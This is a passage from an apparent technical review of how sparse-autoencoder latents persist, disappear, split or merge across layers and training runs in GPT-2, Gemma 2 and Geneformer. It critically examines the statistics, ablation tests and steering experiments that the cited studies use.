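The latents probably have a simpler explanation than their labels suggest. Balcells and colleagues took the residual stream as it enters each layer, so at layer 0 it contains only the token and its position. A latent there can't detect whether a word belongs to a company's name. But GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Life" with and without a space before it, and the two latents may simply respond to one token each. The layer 1 latent would then be a sensible OR that fires on either spelling. If the spellings account for 6,000 and 1,000 tokens and the layer 1 latent fires on 10,000, the joint necessity is 0.7, and something else, perhaps "LIFE", accounts for the remaining 3,000.

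Both statistics take little extra work. Let D be the number of tokens on which the two upstream latents fire together, A_1 and A_2 their separate firings, and B the downstream latent's firings. When the pairwise scores are close to 1,

joint sufficiency ≈ B / D

joint necessity ≈ (A_1 + A_2 − D) / B

D is the only new number, and it compares two latents in the same dictionary. The graph lacks D because it only has comparisons between neighbouring layers, but a researcher could count D for the candidate gates alone.

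In a real AND or OR, both upstream latents should also contribute. If the place-name latent fired everywhere the Baltic latent did, requiring both would be the same as requiring the Baltic latent alone. The joint sufficiency of a real AND should therefore be clearly higher than either latent's own, and so should the joint necessity of a real OR.

A score of 0.999 also needs enough firings to be reliable. A latent with fewer than 1,000 firings can reach it only with no exceptions, but 300 firings without an exception are still compatible with a true rate of about 99%. Errors also add up across inputs, so if ten upstream latents each have a necessity of 0.99, the guaranteed overlap falls to 90%.

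Balcells and colleagues judged the groups by hand and found those from necessity and sufficiency easier to understand than those from Pearson or Jaccard. For example, one necessity group linked latents for episode numbers and references to specific episodes with a latent for episodes of TV series, while one Pearson group linked latents for contractions and words about completion with a latent for inviting people and sharing information.

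Even a perfect statistical gate only describes when latents fire. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show how interventions can separate gates among model components such as attention heads. They consider two tests: removing an input from a normal run, and restoring it in a run on altered text. Applied to two upstream latents, the tests should give these results:

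| Gate | Remove one latent while both are active | Restore one latent while both are absent |
|---|---|---|
| AND | Downstream latent stops | Downstream latent stays silent |
| OR | Downstream latent continues | Downstream latent fires |
| Sum of both inputs | Downstream latent weakens | Downstream latent partly recovers |

Where both inputs can be active on the same token, both tests are needed, because removal alone would miss an OR and restoration alone would miss an AND. If the two "Life" latents respond to different tokens, neither can act as a backup for the other, and removing the active one should turn off the latent at layer 1.

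### Tracing a latent back to its origin

Laptev and colleagues work backwards from a residual-stream latent at the end of a layer to infer where its direction came from. They use the three nearest-neighbour cosines introduced earlier: s_R for the previous layer's residual stream, s_M for the current layer's MLP output and s_A for its attention output.

The three scores give four types of origin:

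| s_R | s_M and s_A | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Translated: the stream carried the direction over from the previous layer |
| High | At least one high | Processed: a block changed or reinforced an existing direction |
| Low | At least one high | Newborn: a block created the direction |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained by any single latent |

The boundary between high and low varies by layer. The types describe directions, so they can mislead when a dictionary is incomplete. A latent will look newborn if the previous layer's dictionary failed to learn its feature and the MLP writes something similar. A direction split across several latents will look unexplained.

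Repeating the comparison layer by layer gives a flow graph. In their main example, Laptev and colleagues start from a particle physics latent at layer 24 of Gemma 2 2B. From layer 8 to layer 24, nearly all of its residual-stream predecessors have labels about physics or scientific measurement. The latent at layer 17 has an s_R of 0.48 and an s_M of 0.79, and the matched MLP latent has a label about gauge theories. The labels become more theoretical after layer 17, so the MLP may have added that aspect.

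The early part of the graph is less convincing. At layer 7, s_R is only 0.30 and s_M is 0.82. Laptev and colleagues call this latent processed, but those scores better fit their description of a newborn latent. If it is newborn, the chain from layer 0 to layer 6 may not belong to the same feature. The label at layer 0 is about neglect or care in family relationships, which has no obvious connection with physics. Nearest-neighbour matching always finds a predecessor, so a flow graph needs a cut-off to end a chain. In a later experiment, Laptev and colleagues cut the graph wherever s_R fell below 0.5, which would have ended this chain at layer 17.

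Earlier research had found that strongly amplifying a latent labelled as mentions of London made the model write about fashion shows and exhibitions. In the latent's flow graph, many of the predecessors in the first half of the model have labels about fashion, so the latent may have inherited that meaning. But Laptev and colleagues already knew the outcome when they looked at the graph. A better test would use graphs to predict the side effects of amplifying a latent before anyone has tried it.

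### Removing upstream latents in GPT-2

An edge between two correlated latents can have several causal explanations. The upstream latent's direction may remain in the residual stream, where the downstream autoencoder detects it again. A block may read that direction and write a different one, which the downstream latent detects. Or the latents may respond to separate properties that occur together, with no influence between the latents.

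Balcells and colleagues tested for influence by removing one upstream latent at a time, keeping the reconstruction error in place as in the procedure described earlier. They measured the absolute value of the average change in the downstream latent's activation. For each similarity measure, they divided the scores into ten ranges and sampled ten pairs from each range at each of the 11 layer transitions, or 1,100 pairs in all. Sampling by range was sensible because a simple random sample would have contained almost no high-scoring pairs.

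The average effect rose with the score for all four measures, though the relationship was weakest for Jaccard. Balcells and colleagues conclude that the scores are at least weak indicators of causal effect, and that the graph's edges often but not always correspond to causal relationships.

Their effect measure may hide some of the relationship. They used the raw change in activation, although some latents have much larger activations than others, so a drop from 50 to 45 counts as a larger effect than a drop from 2 to 0. They also took the absolute value, which removes whether the upstream latent promoted or suppressed the downstream one.

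They also point out that if either of two sibling latents can make a downstream latent fire, removing one may have no visible effect because the other is still active. Finding no effect is then not evidence that the removed latent isn't a cause. How serious this is depends on the path between the latents. An autoencoder's encoder adds up contributions from the stream before it applies its activation function. If two siblings each contribute 6 directly and the downstream latent's threshold is 5, removing one lowers the activation from 12 to 6, so the latent still fires but the drop is measurable. Complete masking is more likely when a block between the layers produces the same output from either sibling. Removing both siblings together would reveal the dependence, but testing every possible group of siblings would take far too many runs.

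Ablating a latent can weaken its downstream match even if the layer in between did nothing. Latents are part of the autoencoders, not the model, so ablating one means subtracting a direction from the residual stream. A downstream latent that detects nearly the same direction will then weaken. For a latent that merely persists, the ablation mostly confirms that the stream carries information forward. To test whether a block was involved, one could remove the direction only from the block's input and leave it in the stream.

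*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) reports an experiment that ablated every latent in one layer of a model trained on biological cells instead of language. The experiment removed 4,065 latents at layer 5 one at a time and measured the effects on latents at layers 6, 11 and 17. It found 1,393,850 edges with a sizeable and consistent effect, an average of about 343 per latent, and only eight latents had none. If language models behave similarly, a graph that links each latent to its closest match will show only a small part of what the latent influences.

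*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) estimates effects between latents directly instead of starting from correlations. It uses attribution edges, whose weights approximate how much a small change in one latent would change another. For the 40 strongest edges between layers in each graph, the predicted direction of the effect was right almost 100% of the time, and at least 95% of the time in every graph. Such edges are better evidence of causation than correlations are, but testing the strongest ones provides little evidence about the weak ones. The estimated effect sizes also became less accurate in longer conversations.

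### Deactivating predecessors in Gemma

Laptev and colleagues ran a similar test on their flow graphs. They took 35 passages of web text, picked five random tokens from each, and sampled up to 25 active residual-stream latents per token at each of layers 6, 12 and 18. This gave 13,106 latents. For each one with an active predecessor, they subtracted the predecessor's contribution from the relevant vector and checked whether the target latent stopped firing. They also calculated

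activation change = 1 − new activation / old activation

which is 1 when the target falls silent and 0 when nothing happens. Dividing by the old activation makes strong and weak latents comparable, which the GPT-2 experiment didn't do.

Removing the predecessor with the highest cosine silenced the target much more often than removing a random one of the five closest. Removing all five worked about as well as removing the closest when the active predecessors came from the MLP or attention output alone. Removing a predecessor also had a larger effect when it was the only active one, as expected if several predecessors contribute to the same latent. When predecessors in both the previous stream and a block were active, silencing the target usually required removing all of them.

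Part of this result follows from geometry. If a target latent detects and writes the same direction and has an activation of 10, subtracting a vector of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 to that direction lowers the activation to 1, while a cosine of 0.6 lowers it only to 4. Subtracting the closest match should therefore lower the activation more than subtracting a random one of the top five, even if the match had no other significance. This applies most clearly to MLP predecessors, since the model adds the MLP's output directly to the stream. When the predecessor is in the previous layer's stream, the blocks in between can also change their outputs in response.

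A stricter control would subtract a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) recommends edits of matched size. It also distinguishes between showing that a manipulation has an effect and explaining what the model does without it.

The choice of latents also affects the success rate. Laptev and colleagues could only remove active predecessors, so they left out targets that had none, the largest group in their earlier comparison. Inactive matches can be a serious problem. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports tests on autoencoders whose true features were known in advance. In a deliberately degraded one, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired when their feature appeared alone, and removing them had no effect. Across that autoencoder and a good one, cosine similarity correlated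 at 0.657 with the logarithm of how specifically removing a latent affected its target.

In the Gemma experiment, the target was in many cases as likely to keep firing with no active predecessor after the removal as to stop. Laptev and colleagues take this to mean that their graphs miss some dependencies. Removing an MLP predecessor also sometimes made an attention predecessor appear, which is odder because the attention block runs before the MLP in the same layer. They attribute this to sporadic behaviour, which suggests that some of the changes in the other groups may be noise too.

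### Steering with a flow graph

Steering means changing a model's output by strengthening or weakening chosen directions in its activations. Laptev and colleagues used flow graphs to find related latents in other layers, then changed them all at once. In one experiment they tried to stop Gemma writing about scientific concepts after a prompt about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. They started with ten latents, mostly from layers 18 to 24, and extended the set with flow graphs. GPT-4o mini rated each text for topic and coherence, and the combined score was

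(1 − topic score) × coherence

Weakening the latents from layer 0 up to a chosen layer worked better than changing one layer at a time, and both worked better than using only the original ten. The multi-layer version was also less sensitive to how strongly each latent was changed. Laptev and colleagues suggest that many small changes distort the model's activations less than one large change.

The opposite task gave more mixed results. They tried to make the model write about anger, mental health, weddings or religion by strengthening a latent at layer 12 and its matches in other layers. Changing several layers usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent. In a smaller test on research methodology, steering worked best at layer 5, although none of the ten starting latents came from before layer 12. They had not properly tuned the settings for that test, so the exact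 layer may not mean much.

These experiments show that flow graphs can find useful latents, but are weak evidence that the graphs' edges are causal. The researchers checked the latents' meanings by hand before including them, and the extended sets contained more latents than the originals. Any collection of physics latents from different layers might have done equally well. A fair comparison would choose the same number of latents by their labels alone and change the stream by the same total amount.

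### Finding wrong explanations

An edge doesn't have to be causal to be useful for checking automatic labels. If two latents have almost the same firing pattern but quite different labels, at least one label is probably wrong or too vague. Balcells and colleagues looked for such pairs and then read the tokens that activated each latent most strongly. Besides the mislabelled "pad" latent, they found these:

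| GPT-3.5's label for the upstream latent | What it responds to | Label of the downstream latent | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific geographical location | "ria" | The term "ria" | 0.992 |
| Names followed by a country or position | "aur" | The word "aur" | 0.998 |

A mismatch between neighbours' labels marks them for checking but doesn't identify which one is wrong, and two neighbours can share the same mistake. A long chain helps because it has several labels for nearly the same firing pattern, so a label that disagrees with all the others stands out.

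Graph neighbours can also distinguish latents whose labels are too similar to tell apart. A May 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes two latents that both seem to be about green. They promote and suppress completely different downstream latents, and one connects to latents for writing hexadecimal colour codes. Giving a language model information about downstream neighbours also modestly improved its predictions of which latent in a set would have a steering effect on a given prompt.

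## What it means when a latent persists or disappears

Long chains of matches, like the one for "panic", are not typical in GPT-2 small. In 2024, Balcells and colleagues sorted the model's latents into three groups, counting two latents as a match if their Pearson correlation was at least 0.95. A latent passes through if it matches at least one latent in the next dictionary, and disappears if it matches none. It appears if it matches no latent in the previous dictionary. More than half of the latents appear and disappear at each layer, and the share rises to about 80% in the later layers.

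Balcells and colleagues suggest that early layers may build features for later use, after which the model drops them from the residual stream. This is a claim about GPT-2 itself, but the counts only compare pairs of dictionaries.

### From a missing match to a missing feature

Suppose a latent at layer 5 has no match at layer 6. The argument that the model has stopped representing its feature runs as follows:

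1. No latent in the layer 6 dictionary reaches the cut-off.
2. If that dictionary had a latent for the feature, the score would pick it out.
3. The cut-off is low enough to accept that latent.
4. The dictionary has a latent for every feature in the stream at layer 6.
5. So the stream at layer 6 no longer contains the feature.

Only the first line is an observation. Several other things could leave the latent without a match while the stream still carries the feature:

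| What may have happened | Why there is no match | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Several new latents share the old one's firings | High necessity with each of them |
| Specialisation | The new latent fires in only one of the old contexts | High necessity, low sufficiency |
| Merging | One new latent covers several old ones | High sufficiency, low necessity |
| Rotated direction | The decoder cosine falls | High activation correlation |
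| Uneven L0 | One dictionary's latents fire on more tokens | A repeat with similar L0 values |
| Training randomness | The next autoencoder happened to learn other latents | A second run with a new seed |
| Omission | The feature is only in the reconstruction error | A search of the error for the old direction |

Splits and merges can inflate the turnover. If a latent splits into equal halves, neither half reaches the cut-off, so the split counts as one disappearance and two appearances. If two equally common latents merge, the merge counts as two disappearances and one appearance. Two dictionaries with as many merges as splits would have the same width and a high turnover, even if the stream had lost nothing.

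Some of the pairs that Balcells and colleagues list look like specialisation, but real cases don't always fit the table's categories neatly. A layer 8 latent labelled as responding to long number sequences has a correlation of 0.82 with a layer 9 latent for phone numbers. The layer 8 latent counts as having disappeared unless it has a closer partner. Another pair resembles the earlier money and dollar example, with a latent for currency amounts at layer 2 and one for dollar amounts at layer 3. The pair's necessity is only 0.64, though, so the dollar latent often fires where the currency latent is inactive or below its threshold.

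Uneven L0 across layers could affect every latent in a dictionary. In the dictionaries that Balagansky and colleagues used, L0 drops from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3. If every latent kept its feature but fired proportionally less often, the highest possible correlation for on/off latents would be about 0.65, so all of them would be counted as disappearing at a cut-off of 0.95. The real effect should be smaller, because a sparser dictionary probably drops mostly weak firings, which affect Pearson correlation less.

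Some latents would go unmatched between layers even if the features stayed the same, because autoencoder training is random. Autoencoders trained on the same layer with different seeds also leave many latents unmatched.

### Searching the reconstruction error

Balcells and colleagues tested the omission explanation. An autoencoder splits the next layer's stream x into a reconstruction x̂ and an error ε. If the stream still carries a feature along its old direction, but the next dictionary has no latent for it, at least part of the feature should end up in the error. The test works like this:

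1. Run 10 million tokens through the model and find the tokens on which the lost latent fires. The paper sets the minimum at 10% of the latent's maximum activation in its description of the method, and at 0.1% in the caption to its plots.
2. On each of these tokens, pass the next layer's stream through that layer's autoencoder and subtract the reconstruction to get ε.
3. Compute ε · d, where d is the lost latent's decoder vector, and plot it against the latent's activation.

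If the whole feature were in the error, an activation of 10 would go with a projection of about 10, and the points would form a rising line. Balcells and colleagues saw no sign of this. They conclude that the features no longer exist downstream, possibly because they split or merged with others.

The result is reasonable evidence against omission, at least for features that keep their direction. But it doesn't show that the features have left the stream, since

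x · d = x̂ · d + ε · d

and the test only measures the last term. Suppose the stream still has a component of 10 along the "panic" direction, and several other latents together reconstruct 9.5 of it. The error then contains only 0.5, and the test finds almost nothing even though the stream has lost nothing. The same thing happens when a feature splits or merges, because the new latents reconstruct it.

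The choice of latents matters too. Balcells and colleagues tested only latents whose necessity was below 0.4 with every latent in the next layer, which is a different group from those that disappeared at a correlation of 0.95. The 0.4 threshold also excludes clean splits. If a latent that fires on 1,000 tokens splits into five that fire on 200 each, its necessity with each of the five is 1. If three equally common latents merge into one, each has a necessity of only 0.33, so all three would qualify. Merging therefore fits the tested latents better than the other explanation Balcells and colleagues offer.

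As a positive control, one could delete from the next dictionary a latent with a known match, recompute the error and check whether the projection recovers the missing feature. To look for features that have changed direction, one could train a linear classifier to predict from the next layer's stream whether the lost latent fired. Success would suggest that the stream still carries the information, although the classifier might only be detecting the token.

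### How long matches last in Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues measured persistence over longer distances. In 2024 they matched the latents at layers 10, 12 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B with those of every later layer, both directly and by chaining one-to-one pairings between neighbouring layers. A language model compared the labels of the matched latents, scoring them 3 for the same meaning, 2 for a possible match and 1 for different meanings. The average score declined gradually, but Balagansky and colleagues judged the similarity significant for about five layers. Chained matches worked well over short distances, especially in later layers, but diverged over longer ones.

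Five layers is not the lifespan of a typical latent. An average score of 2 could mean that every pair is a possible match, or that half the pairs have the same meaning and half have nothing in common. The last layer is 25, so paths from layer 20 couldn't have spanned more than five layers. Because the pairing is one-to-one, a latent's disappearance shows up only as a lower label score.

The eight groups into which Laptev and colleagues sorted active latents, according to which of their nearest neighbours also fired, give a backward view of the same model. The size of these groups changes with depth:

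- From layer 0 to layer 5, the pattern is unsettled. Laptev and colleagues put this down to an early stage of processing that stabilises by about layer 5.
- From layer 6 to layer 15, the shares are fairly steady.
- From layer 16 onwards, more latents have an active partner only in the previous stream. The group with only an MLP partner has a bump around layer 18 and then shrinks.

Laptev and colleagues infer that the later layers form fewer new features. This seems plausible for the text they used, although results differed between datasets in the later layers, and the Python code contained the least natural language. The small share of latents with an attention partner could come from the attention autoencoders, which they trained themselves, but they found a somewhat similar pattern in Llama. Their label "From nowhere" for latents with no active partner overstates the evidence, since such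 a latent may combine several earlier ones.

This adds to the earlier contrast between Gemma and GPT-2 small, whose later layers have the highest turnover. It is not yet clear whether the models or the methods cause the difference.

### One measure on both models

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a partial answer in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They mainly studied latents that respond to one word and its variants, but they also tracked all latents by decoder direction in both models. Their GPT-2 dictionaries come from the same family that Balcells and colleagues used. They count a latent as lost if no decoder vector in the next dictionary reaches a cosine similarity of 0.3 with its own.

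| Transition | Lost in GPT-2 small | Lost in Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to 1 | 86.8% | 82.8% |
| Layer 1 to 2 | 16.0% | 51.9% |
| Later layers | 30–40% | Under 5% |

After layer 1, GPT-2 loses more latents with depth and Gemma loses fewer. This contrast therefore doesn't depend on using activations for one model and weights for the other. It could still come from differences between their dictionaries, because the Gemma Scope autoencoders share a seed.

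GPT-2 loses most of its latents at the first transition when they are matched by decoder direction, but matching by activation correlation shows less turnover in the early layers than in the later ones. The "panic" latent, for example, passes from layer 0 to layer 1 with a correlation of 0.97. A rotation would explain both results. GPT-2's layer 0 dictionary describes only the token and its position, so the first block could write each token's identity along a new direction while the latents continued to fire on the same words.

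Cho and colleagues also compared the 50 main directions of the decoder vectors at neighbouring layers. On a scale where 1 means the same subspace and 0 means perpendicular ones, GPT-2 scores 0.26 for the first transition and above 0.9 for later ones, which fits an early rotation. Gemma averages only 0.51 from layer 5 onwards, even though it loses far fewer latents there than GPT-2. In those layers, Gemma therefore looks more stable than GPT-2 when individual latents are compared, but less stable when the comparison is between the spaces they span.

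The cut-off of 0.3 is lenient. Cho and colleagues chose it because it is three times the average similarity of random pairs, but a latent's match is the most similar of 24,576 candidates, not a random one. If that many random directions were spread evenly through GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the best match would have a cosine of about 0.15. Real decoder vectors are more clustered, which raises the similarity expected by chance. The latent for "make sure" that Bussmann and Leask examined had three neighbours with cosines of 0.30 to 0.35, and none was a true counterpart.

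### Do persistent latents keep their meaning?

Cho and colleagues compared the labels of matched latents to check whether a stable direction means a stable feature. They gave each match a Z-score, the number of standard deviations by which its similarity exceeds the average for random pairs. They used sentence embeddings to measure how similar the two labels were. In GPT-2, pairs with a Z-score above 50 had an average label similarity of 0.682, compared with 0.157 for pairs below 5. In Gemma, the figures were 0.61 and 0.32.

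They conclude that persistence reflects real continuity of meaning, but the strongly persistent pairs are mostly latents for proper names, such as "Cruz", "Matt" and "Scott". Labels for such latents tend to quote the word itself. In GPT-2, 64% of the single-token latents had labels containing their top token, against 8% of the other latents. Two labels that both mention "Cruz" will look alike in almost any comparison. The gap between 0.682 and 0.157 may therefore be partly a difference between name latents and other latents. Comparing name latents only with each other, at different levels of persistence, would separate the effect of persistence from the effect of being a name.

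The size of the persistent group is also unclear. The examples come from layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, where only two latents per layer meet the strict definition of a single-token latent, so the description of the group must use a looser definition. The Z-scores are hard to interpret too. Since a cosine can't exceed 1, a Z-score above 50 requires the cosines of random pairs to have a standard deviation below 0.02, but evenly spread directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.036.

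### Few shared directions but many links

*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) found much higher turnover in Geneformer, a model of single-cell gene activity whose tokens are genes instead of words. Each of its 18 layers had an autoencoder with 4,608 latents, 32 active per token. Only 2% to 3% of latents had a match in the adjacent layer, where a match meant a decoder cosine above 0.7. Of the latents at layer 0, 114 had a match at layer 1, 67 at layer 4, 10 at layer 8 and none from layer 12 onwards.

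Yet almost every latent had a link to a later layer when Kendiukhov compared activations. The measure was pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares the number of joint firings with the number expected by chance. With the same counts as before, it is

PMI = log₂( N C / (A B) )

Two latents count as linked when their PMI is above 3, meaning they fire together more than eight times as often as expected by chance. In three pairs of layers, each five or six layers apart, between 97.4% and 99.8% of latents had at least one such link. Kendiukhov concludes that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer and passes information between different sets of latents.

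The two results look contradictory mainly because one test is very strict and the other very lenient. The average latent here fires on one token in 144, or about 3,470 of the 500,000 tokens in the sample. Two unrelated latents this frequent would fire together about 24 times, so a link requires about 193 joint firings. That is less than 6% of either latent's firings. For on/off latents, it corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.05, half the minimum score that Balcells and colleagues kept.

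Rare latents need even fewer joint firings to be linked. If a latent fires 50 times, three joint firings with an average latent are enough. Among 4,608 independent candidates, about 25 should reach that number by chance. Kendiukhov set the threshold for links within a layer with a permutation test but used a fixed PMI threshold for links between layers, so it's hard to say how many of the links between layers are meaningful.

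The claim that the model rebuilds its content also needs more support. Decoder cosines would be low too if directions rotated between layers, or if the autoencoders learned different latents for the same content. Training a second autoencoder on one of the layers would show how much of the turnover comes from training alone. Correlating activations between adjacent layers would help identify rotations.

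### Why the persistence rates can't be ranked

Each study counts something different, so the results don't establish that Geneformer changes its features fastest, GPT-2 more slowly and Gemma slowest.

| | Test for a match | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balcells and colleagues | Pearson of at least 0.95 | All latents in GPT-2 small | About 80% turnover in later layers |
| Cho and colleagues | Decoder cosine of 0.3 | All latents in GPT-2 small | 30–40% lost in later layers |
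| Kendiukhov | Decoder cosine above 0.7 | All latents in Geneformer | 97–98% lost |
| Balagansky and colleagues | One-to-one pairing, then label ratings | About 100 paths in Gemma 2 2B | Similar for about five layers |
| Laptev and colleagues | Nearest neighbour fires on the same token | Latents active on sampled tokens in Gemma 2 2B | More carried over in later layers |

With the same GPT-2 model and family of dictionaries, about 80% of latents turn over in the later layers by one test and 30% to 40% by the other, so the rate depends heavily on the test. Either rate would also change with its cut-off. At a Pearson cut-off of 1, Balcells and colleagues found virtually no latents that pass through. A cosine of 0.3 is also weaker evidence of a match in GPT-2's 768 dimensions than in Gemma's 2,304, where chance similarities are smaller.

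Laptev and colleagues' shares also differ because the team sampled latents that were active on particular tokens. A latent that fires on one token in 100 is 100 times as likely to be in such a sample as one that fires on one token in 10,000. If 20% of a dictionary's latents persist and fire 16 times as often as the rest, they would make up 80% of the sample, even though 80% of the dictionary's latents disappear. A late layer could therefore have high turnover across its whole dictionary but low turnover among the sampled latents.

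Comparing models would require using the same score on dictionaries of similar width and L0, expressing each result relative to chance, and subtracting the turnover between two dictionaries trained on the same layer with different seeds.

### What a match leaves open

A match doesn't show that the model left the feature alone. If d is the feature's direction, and a and m are the outputs that the layer's attention and MLP blocks add to the stream, then

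x_next · d = x · d + a · d + m · d

The same final value can come about in several ways:

| | Stream before | Attention adds | MLP adds | Stream after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carried unchanged | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Reinforced | 6 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Removed and recomputed | 10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

If these proportions hold on every token, latents before and after the layer will correlate perfectly in all three cases, and their decoder vectors may be identical too. Recording the blocks' outputs is enough to measure the contributions separately and distinguish the cases. Testing whether the new output depends on the old feature would still require an intervention.

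Two latents can also match because both depend on the same token. The word "Cruz" affects the stream at every layer, so autoencoders at layers 5 and 6 can each learn to detect it even if the blocks do nothing with it. This probably accounts for many of the closest matches. The words and fragments "panic", "pad", "ria" and "aur" have latents that pass through GPT-2 small with correlations of at least 0.96. Cho and colleagues found that single-token latents also keep their direction better from layer 0 to layer 1, with an average Z-score of 10.7 compared with 4.0 for other latents.

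Correlating the two latents only over occurrences of "Cruz" would test this. If their activations still correlate, they share some response to the context; if not, they match only because both respond to the word. A high correlation cut-off may favour such word-only matches, and the share of latents that pass through would then reflect how many word detectors a dictionary contains more than how much processing a layer does.

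A latent can persist across layers without being important. In Geneformer, 98.2% of the layer 0 latents lasted for three layers or fewer, and 59.6% of those were statistically associated with a known biological category. The remaining 1.8%, about 83 latents, lasted for four to ten layers, and only 3.7% of those (about three latents) had such an association.

### Sharing latents across layers by design

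Balcells and colleagues point out that pass-through latents take up space in each dictionary without adding new information. They suggest that autoencoders spanning several layers could be more efficient. The same latent in such an autoencoder could represent a feature at every layer, which would also remove the need for matching.

*Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trains a single autoencoder on residual-stream vectors from every layer, treating each vector as a separate example. The autoencoder's reconstruction error and effect on the model's predictions are comparable to those of single-layer autoencoders. Each latent has the same index at every layer, so one can directly check the layers at which it is active.

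Even when all layers share one dictionary, a latent is more likely to be active at just one layer than at several on a single token. Differences between training runs can't explain why a latent in a shared dictionary stops firing from one layer to the next, so they may not fully explain the turnover in separately trained dictionaries either.

The result could still come from the design's assumption that a feature has the same direction at every layer. If the direction for "panic" rotates between layers 2 and 3, the autoencoder needs a separate latent for each direction, and both will look short-lived. The paper tests this by first passing the activations through a tuned lens, a set of learned transformations that translate each layer's activations into the form used at the last layer. Surprisingly, this did not obviously increase the number of layers at which latents were active. Changes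 of direction that the lens can correct are therefore unlikely to be the main reason latents look short-lived, although the lens may miss other changes.

Cross-layer crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, make a different trade. Laptev and colleagues describe them as an architecture that ensures persistent collections of features by design. A crosscoder reads the activations of several layers together and computes one activation f_i for each latent. It then reconstructs each layer l with that layer's own decoder vectors:

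x̂_l = b_l + f_1 d_1,l + f_2 d_2,l + … + f_M d_M,l

| | Activation on a token | Decoder vector |
|---|---|---|
| Separate autoencoders | Different at each layer | Different at each layer |
| Multi-layer autoencoder | Different at each layer | Shared |
| Crosscoder | Shared | Different at each layer |

A crosscoder can represent "panic" with one latent even if the feature's direction changes between layers, because the decoder vectors d_2 and d_3 can point in different directions. But this works only if the feature is active on the same tokens at every layer, with the same relative strength. If a general "evidence" feature at layer 2 is replaced by one for evidence in court at layer 4, a single latent can't represent the change.

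The shared activation also limits what a crosscoder can show about timing. Information from layer 6 can activate a latent that helps reconstruct layer 5, even if the model had not yet computed the feature at that layer. The length of a latent's decoder vector at each layer roughly shows where the feature is present, but only on average across inputs. If the model keeps a "panic" feature through layer 8 in news stories but drops it after layer 5 in fiction, a single latent will have somewhat shorter decoder vectors at layers 6 to 8, and those lengths will be the same for both kinds of text.

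## Matching latents across widths and training runs

Comparing two dictionaries for the same layer serves as a control for comparing dictionaries across layers. Both autoencoders receive the same activation vectors, so no attention or MLP block can have rotated, erased or rebuilt a feature between them. If a latent in one dictionary has no match in the other, the cause must be the autoencoders or the matching rule. Missing matches of this kind are common enough to affect how one should interpret turnover between layers.

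### Two seeds for one layer

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders with 32,768 latents on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, using 8 billion tokens of text. They counted a latent as shared between two dictionaries if the decoder and encoder assignments both matched it to the same partner with a cosine of at least 0.7. By this rule, two dictionaries trained from different seeds shared only 42% of their latents.

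Matching latents separately by encoder and decoder vectors provides a check on each assignment. The average cosine similarity was 0.72 when the two assignments gave a latent the same partner and 0.33 when they gave it different ones. This makes sense because a latent with no counterpart still gets a leftover partner, which needn't be the same in both assignments.

Paulo and Belrose added seven more seeds, for nine dictionaries in total. About 35% of the latents in a dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of a match in each dictionary, only about 1.3% (0.58⁸) would have no match at all. So matches are spread unevenly, with some latents turning up in nearly every run and others in almost none. The unmatched share fell slowly as they added seeds, and a curve that levels off above zero fitted it best. The latents that fired most often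 tended to have a match in all eight other dictionaries and the rarest ones in none, although many unmatched latents fired more often than the average latent with eight matches.

Some unmatched latents are easy to interpret, so a good label doesn't guarantee that a latent will also appear in a run with another seed. For example, given the label of an unmatched latent for country names in Supreme Court citations, a language model could tell active from inactive passages with 86.5% accuracy. Paulo and Belrose called unmatched latents "orphans" in the first version of their paper, from January 2025. In the 2026 conference version, they call them "unpaired" and report the same headline percentages.

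The match rate fell as Paulo and Belrose increased the autoencoder's width or the number of active latents per token, and rose with longer training. It was lower in the early layers and the last layer of Pythia than in the middle. In Llama 3 8B, dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. Model size may not be the reason, because these dictionaries were also four times as wide as the main Pythia ones. On GPT-2, ReLU and Gated autoencoders with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK ones. Earlier studies of GPT-2 had found over 90% agreement using smaller ReLU dictionaries.

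### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each individual latent comes back. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 7, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. For every latent in one dictionary, they calculated

reappearance rate = dictionaries with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 / 95

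The average rate was about 0.75. Around 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

An average of 0.75 means that a typical pair of these dictionaries shares about 75% of its latents, far more than the 42% in Pythia. The matching rule explains part of the gap, since Gerasimov and colleagues put no condition on the encoder vectors. Their dictionaries were also half as wide and were trained on activations from a different model at a different position. Nearest-neighbour matching probably doesn't explain the gap, because a one-to-one assignment gave them almost the same matches.

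Stable latents contribute more to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than unstable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of stable or unstable latents from the reconstruction, making the unstable groups four times as large. Unstable latents fire on about 0.18% of tokens and stable ones on 0.44%, so the unstable groups fired more often in total. Removing them still changed the reconstruction only slightly, and it raised the model's prediction error much less than removing the stable groups did. The word "substring" appeared in about 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% of those for stable latents, which more often responded to phrases or broader meanings.

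Why would a latent fail to come back if the activations are the same? One possibility is that two autoencoders divide the same region of the activation space differently. Suppose one dictionary has four latents with perpendicular directions e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄. Another could use these four instead:

½(e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + e₄)

½(e₁ + e₂ − e₃ − e₄)

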